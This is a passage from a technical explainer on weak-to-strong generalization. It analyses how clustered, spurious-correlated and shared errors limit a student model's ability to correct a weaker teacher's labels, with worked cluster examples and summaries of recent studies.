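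The random-feature model explains how the student ignores part of the teacher's error, whereas the expansion theorem relies on an assumption about robustness for this. But the random-feature result requires a particular input distribution, a particular kind of network and a well-chosen stopping time. Oliveira and Paquette show that the improvement is not always quadratic when the true function mixes several degrees of complexity, because the components need different stopping times.

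## Why clustered and correlated errors defeat the argument

The correction theorem relies on correct labels spreading through links from good points to bad ones. A bad point whose neighbours are all bad has no such link. If many bad points lie together in the student's representation, away from the good points of their class, a student that gives neighbours the same label will usually repeat the teacher's mistake on all of them. If some good points lie among them, the student may get those wrong too.

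### The limit set by isolated errors

Suppose that a share β of the bad points in a class have no good neighbours. (In the section on consistency, β stood for a share of link weight.) All the good points together then reach at most a share 1 − β of the bad ones. If some classifier in the student class F is right and robust at every good point, the good-to-bad expansion factor c is therefore at most 1 − β. The lowest error that the theorem can certify is α(1 − c), which is then at least

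**αβ.**

If F contains no such classifier, c can be somewhat higher, but the limit on the certified error stays the same, because no link forces a correction at an isolated point. With α = 0.2 and a quarter of the bad points isolated, the certified error is at least 0.05.

Bad-to-good expansion has the same limit. The isolated points have no good neighbours, so if some classifier in F is robust at exactly these bad points and gets them wrong, the bad-to-good condition fails unless q is at least β. With q = β and a fully robust student, the bad-to-good bound becomes 2αβ + d − α. The theorem also implies that this student corrects at least a fraction 1 − β of the bad points, so d is at least α(1 − β) and the bound is again at least αβ.

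This limit applies to the guarantee, and a particular student may do better. For instance, a linear classifier may be unable to separate an isolated group from the rest of its class, and so label the group correctly even though nothing links the group to the rest.

The film-review experiment could not have revealed isolated points directly, because Lang and colleagues generated a correctly labelled rewrite for every bad point they measured. Isolation could appear only as a low expansion factor, if the student mislabelled the rewrites.

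### Ten clusters, four arrangements

Suppose a class contains 1,000 reviews in ten clusters of 100, and two reviews are neighbours if and only if they are in the same cluster. There are two labels, and the teacher mislabels 200 reviews, so α = 0.2. The student gives every review in a cluster the weak label that is more common there. No fully robust student fits the weak labels better.

The table compares different placements of the same 200 errors. The last column gives c for the class of all classifiers that are constant on each cluster.

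| Where the 200 errors lie | Bad points corrected | Good points spoiled | Weak error d | True error e | Expansion factor c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in every cluster | 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| One cluster wholly wrong, the rest spread over nine | 100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Two clusters wholly wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Three clusters 60 per cent wrong, the rest spread over seven | 20 | 120 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

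When the errors are spread evenly, the correct label is the majority in every cluster, so the student corrects all 200 mistakes. When the teacher mislabels one whole cluster, the student copies those labels and corrects the other 100 mistakes. When the teacher mislabels two whole clusters, the student reproduces the teacher's labels exactly.

In the last arrangement, the student does worse than its teacher. Each of the three bad clusters contains 60 wrong labels and 40 right ones, so the student gives all 100 reviews the wrong majority label. It corrects 20 mistakes elsewhere but replaces 120 correct labels with wrong ones, which raises the error from 0.2 to 0.3.

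This amplification can at most double the error rate, from α to 2α. The student gets a cluster wrong only if at least half of the cluster's weak labels are wrong, so at least half of the inputs it gets wrong are bad points. With ten equal clusters and a clear wrong majority in each bad one, the worst case at α = 0.2 is a student error of 0.3, because four bad clusters would require a weak-label error rate above 0.2. With many small clusters, the student's error could come close to 0.4.

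The last arrangement also shows that errors can do harm without being isolated. Every bad point has good neighbours, so β = 0 and the isolation limit is 0. But the 180 bad points in the three clusters together have only 120 good neighbours. These 180 are 0.9 of all bad points, and only 0.15 of all good points are neighbours of theirs. The ratio, 0.15/0.9 ≈ 0.17, is below the 0.25 that bad-to-good expansion needs at this α.

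We cannot predict these outcomes from the teacher's accuracy or the weak error. The teacher is 80 per cent accurate in all four cases. The student that fits the weak labels perfectly has an error of 0.2, while the one with the highest weak error makes no mistakes. A perfect student would have d = 0.2 in every case, so in the last three, training on the weak labels favours a worse student over a perfect one. The correction theorem still holds, and its bound equals the student's error wherever c is positive. But we can calculate that bound only if we know c, which depends on where the teacher's errors are.

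### Applying the theorem to parts of a class

One reply is to divide the class and apply the theorem to each part with its own expansion factor. In the second arrangement, the nine mostly correct clusters form a part with α = 0.11 and c = 1, and the theorem guarantees that the student makes no mistakes there. The tenth cluster has α = 1, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The bound for the whole class is still 0.1, since we have to count the tenth cluster as wrong, but we now know which 90 per cent of the class the guarantee covers. In the last arrangement, dividing the class in a similar way gives a guarantee for the seven better clusters but not for the other three.

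To make this division, we must know where the teacher is wrong at least half of the time, and we cannot learn this from weak labels alone. A few true labels are enough to identify a cluster whose weak labels are all wrong. If 60 per cent of the weak labels in a large cluster are wrong, we would need true labels for about 65 randomly chosen examples to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that most of their weak labels are wrong.

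### Rules tied to one feature

A keyword rule fails when a text uses the keyword in an unusual sense, and such texts often have other things in common. Suppose many favourable reviews of horror films praise a "horrible" monster. The two-word teacher labels them all negative. An embedding that partly reflects subject matter places these reviews close together, so they form a cluster of bad points among the positive reviews.

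Favourable horror reviews that contain "incredible" lie in the same region, and the teacher labels those correctly. A consistent student corrects the reviews with "horrible" if the reviews with "incredible" are in the majority, and gets both kinds wrong if they are in the minority, as in the last row of the table.

A different representation can merge such a cluster with correctly labelled ones. In the arrangement with two wholly wrong clusters, suppose a new embedding merges each of them with two correctly labelled clusters from the same class. Each merged cluster then has 300 reviews, of which 100 are bad points. The majority label is correct in both, so the student's error falls from 0.2 to 0. If each wrong cluster merged with only one correct cluster, the vote would be tied.

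Merging can also do harm. If the embedding placed favourable horror reviews next to unfavourable ones, the correct negative labels on the unfavourable reviews would add to the majority that is wrong for the favourable ones. The new representation has to leave out whatever causes the teacher's errors but keep what determines the true label. To choose one, we need to know what the errors have in common, though we don't need to identify each of them.

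### Spurious correlations and minority groups

A spurious correlation is one in which a feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. In a standard example, most cow photographs show pastures and most camel photographs show deserts. A teacher trained on these photographs may label a cow on sand as a camel. Cows on sand form a minority group within their class, and because they share a background, the teacher's mistakes on them may lie close together in the student's representation.

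*Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies whether students improve on their teachers in such cases. In its theoretical model, the labels are numbers. Each input has a core feature, which determines the label apart from random noise, and a group feature, whose average differs between the majority and minority groups. Both teacher and student can represent the true function, but the teacher's representation mixes the core feature with more aspects of the group feature than the student's does. The teacher therefore has more to estimate and makes larger errors when trained on the same amount of data.

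The main result depends on the minority's share of the true-labelled data that trained the teacher, m_T, and its share of the inputs that the teacher then labels for the student, m_S. The student improves on its teacher if these shares are equal and the student has enough data. If they differ, the student's error includes a penalty that tends to grow with (m_S − m_T)², and no amount of teacher-labelled data removes it.

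The penalty arises because a regression is most reliable near the average of its training data. A student that cannot represent the teacher's group features learns the teacher's predictions averaged over its own data. If those data have a different mix of groups from the teacher's training data, this average falls where the teacher's estimates are less reliable.

In the simplest case, the two models' group features have nothing in common. Up to a common factor, we can then write the two errors as

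teacher's error: k + s(m − m_T)²

student's error: 1 + s(m_S − m_T)²

Here m is the minority's share of the test data, and s is the squared distance between the groups in the teacher's representation, relative to the spread within each group. One plus the number of group directions in that representation gives k, which is at least 2. The student's formula omits a term that becomes negligible with enough data.

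Liu and colleagues give an example with m_T = 0.4, m_S = 0.1 and balanced test data. The student's penalty is 0.09s and the teacher's is 0.01s, so the student does worse than its teacher if s is above 12.5(k − 1). For k = 2, that happens when the groups are more than about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The formula may overstate the penalty at such distances, because mixed training data also contain the spread between the groups, which should make the teacher's estimates in that direction more reliable.

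The experiments test the prediction on real images, using five pretrained vision models. The models stay fixed, and only a classifier on top of each is trained. The four datasets link birds to backgrounds, age to gender, objects to backgrounds, and cats or dogs to indoor or outdoor scenes. Minority groups make up between 0 and 5 per cent of the original training sets.

Raising the minority's share of the student's data increased the average gain when the teacher had learned from balanced data. When the teacher had learned from the original imbalanced data, the gain was positive on all four datasets if the student's data were equally imbalanced, but it shrank as the student's data became more balanced.

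Balanced data can make a student worse, and counting the wrong labels in a classification task suggests why. Suppose a teacher mislabels 80 per cent of the minority and 5 per cent of the majority. If the minority makes up 5 per cent of the student's data, about 9 per cent of the labels are wrong. If it makes up half, about 43 per cent are wrong, and most of these errors are in the minority.

### Filtering by confidence

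Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an input belongs to. After the usual training, they train the student again on only the training examples it is most confident about. This second round uses a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a weak label less than cross-entropy does.

The experiments covered 35 combinations of dataset and model pair, each with two kinds of mismatch between the teacher's and the student's data. Average accuracy improved in 67 of the 70 cases. The mean relative improvement over ordinary training ranged from 4.3 to 11.7 per cent across the datasets. On the bird images, accuracy on the worst-served group rose by a relative 21 per cent.

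Selecting confident examples matters most when the teacher's data are imbalanced and the student's are balanced. In this setting, retraining on all the bird images instead of only the confident ones reduced average accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, while returning to ordinary cross-entropy reduced it by 1 point. The confident subset tended to have a smaller share of minority examples, which brought the student's data closer to the teacher's.

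The ten clusters show when such a filter will fail. Suppose the student is most confident where the weak labels are most uniform. If 60 per cent of the labels in three clusters are wrong, dropping the 300 reviews the student is least confident about removes exactly these clusters, and only 20 of the remaining 700 labels are wrong. The student then has no examples from the three clusters, but it no longer learns the wrong label for them.

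When one cluster is wholly mislabelled, the filter raises the share of wrong labels from 20 to 29 per cent. The labels in that cluster are uniform, so the half of the data on which the student is most confident includes all 100 of its reviews, along with 400 from the other nine clusters. About 144 of these 500 labels are wrong. A confidence filter therefore relies on the student being less confident where the teacher is wrong.

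### Blind spots that teacher and student share

A teacher and a student pretrained on similar data may also fail on the same inputs. If neither represents the distinction that a question depends on, a consistent student has little basis for correcting the teacher.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this overlap with a score that corrects for accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of two-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead agree on 91 per cent, the score is 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and treats different wrong answers as disagreement.

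The experiment paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. The score measured how similar each teacher and student were before the student's training. Students more similar to their teachers gained less, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy. It weakened to −0.35 when the accuracy gap between teacher and student was held constant, but remained statistically significant.

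The gain here is the student's improvement over its starting accuracy, so it does not directly measure pseudolabel correction. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent with training, while the teachers' accuracy was 79.2 per cent.

In the same experiment, students trained on true labels averaged 86.3 per cent accuracy. On inputs that such a student got right and the teacher got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9 per cent of the time on average. The paper also estimates a ceiling of 89.2 per cent for combining the capabilities of the teacher and the student trained on true labels. If this counts every input that at least one of them gets right, both were wrong on the remaining 10.8 per cent, which is about half of the teacher's errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 3 per cent of inputs, though some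 of the actual overlap must come from tasks and questions that are hard for any model.

These results fit the idea that shared errors are harder to correct, but they do not show how the errors are distributed in the student's representation. Shared errors scattered among correct labels could still have enough correctly labelled neighbours for the student to correct them. Goel and colleagues also note that they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

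The theory of Liu and colleagues gives some independent support. In their model, the student gains more when its group features overlap less with the teacher's, because it reproduces less of the teacher's error.

Such differences may be getting harder to find. In a comparison of 130 language models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in all three of its datasets. On one leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

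Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are likely to mislead any model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how much agreement each question's wrong options tend to produce. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more failures on average than expected after this correction.

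Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to find pairs of models with more independent errors. They compared how well two models' answers to open-ended questions compress together, after adjusting for the characters in the answers. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose answers had the most structure in common and 0.086 for those with the least. Differences in the answers' meaning alone predicted almost nothing about shared failure. This method could help choose a teacher for a given student, but they did not train students.

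### Several teachers

Using several teachers helps if they mislabel different reviews. Suppose each of three teachers mislabels one whole cluster out of the ten and labels the rest correctly. If the three clusters are different, every review has at least two correct labels, and a majority vote removes all the errors. If all three teachers mislabel the same cluster, the vote keeps every error, and the teachers' agreement makes the wrong labels look reliable.

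*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, shows how much shared errors can reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Part of this shortfall may come from giving weaker models an equal vote.

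Disagreement between teachers is still useful, because when two teachers label an input differently, at least one of them is wrong. We can find these inputs without any true labels and then check them, but this doesn't reveal errors that all the teachers share.

### Relabelling suspect regions

Correcting a few labels can greatly reduce the student's error if they are in the right clusters. In the arrangement where three clusters have 60 per cent of their labels wrong, correcting 11 labels in each of the three leaves 49 wrong out of 100. The correct label then has the majority in every cluster, so 33 corrections reduce the student's error from 0.3 to 0. Correcting all 20 wrong labels in the other seven clusters would not change the student.

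The student disagrees with 40 per cent of the weak labels in these three clusters and with only about 3 per cent elsewhere, so its disagreements can be used to find them. When two clusters are wholly wrong, the student agrees with every weak label, and this method cannot find the errors. Relabelling also takes more work in that case, because changing the majority in each cluster requires 51 corrections.

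Another model could supply the new labels more cheaply than people could, but it may share the errors it is supposed to find. Kim and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. Goel and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-72B, as a judge, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

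If the teacher mislabels a whole cluster and other models mislabel it too, finding that cluster therefore requires true labels from every region of the student's representation. With ten known clusters, five true labels from each would be enough to reveal the two that the teacher gets entirely wrong. With a thousand clusters, the same check would require 5,000 true labels, and it might be simpler to train the student on them directly.
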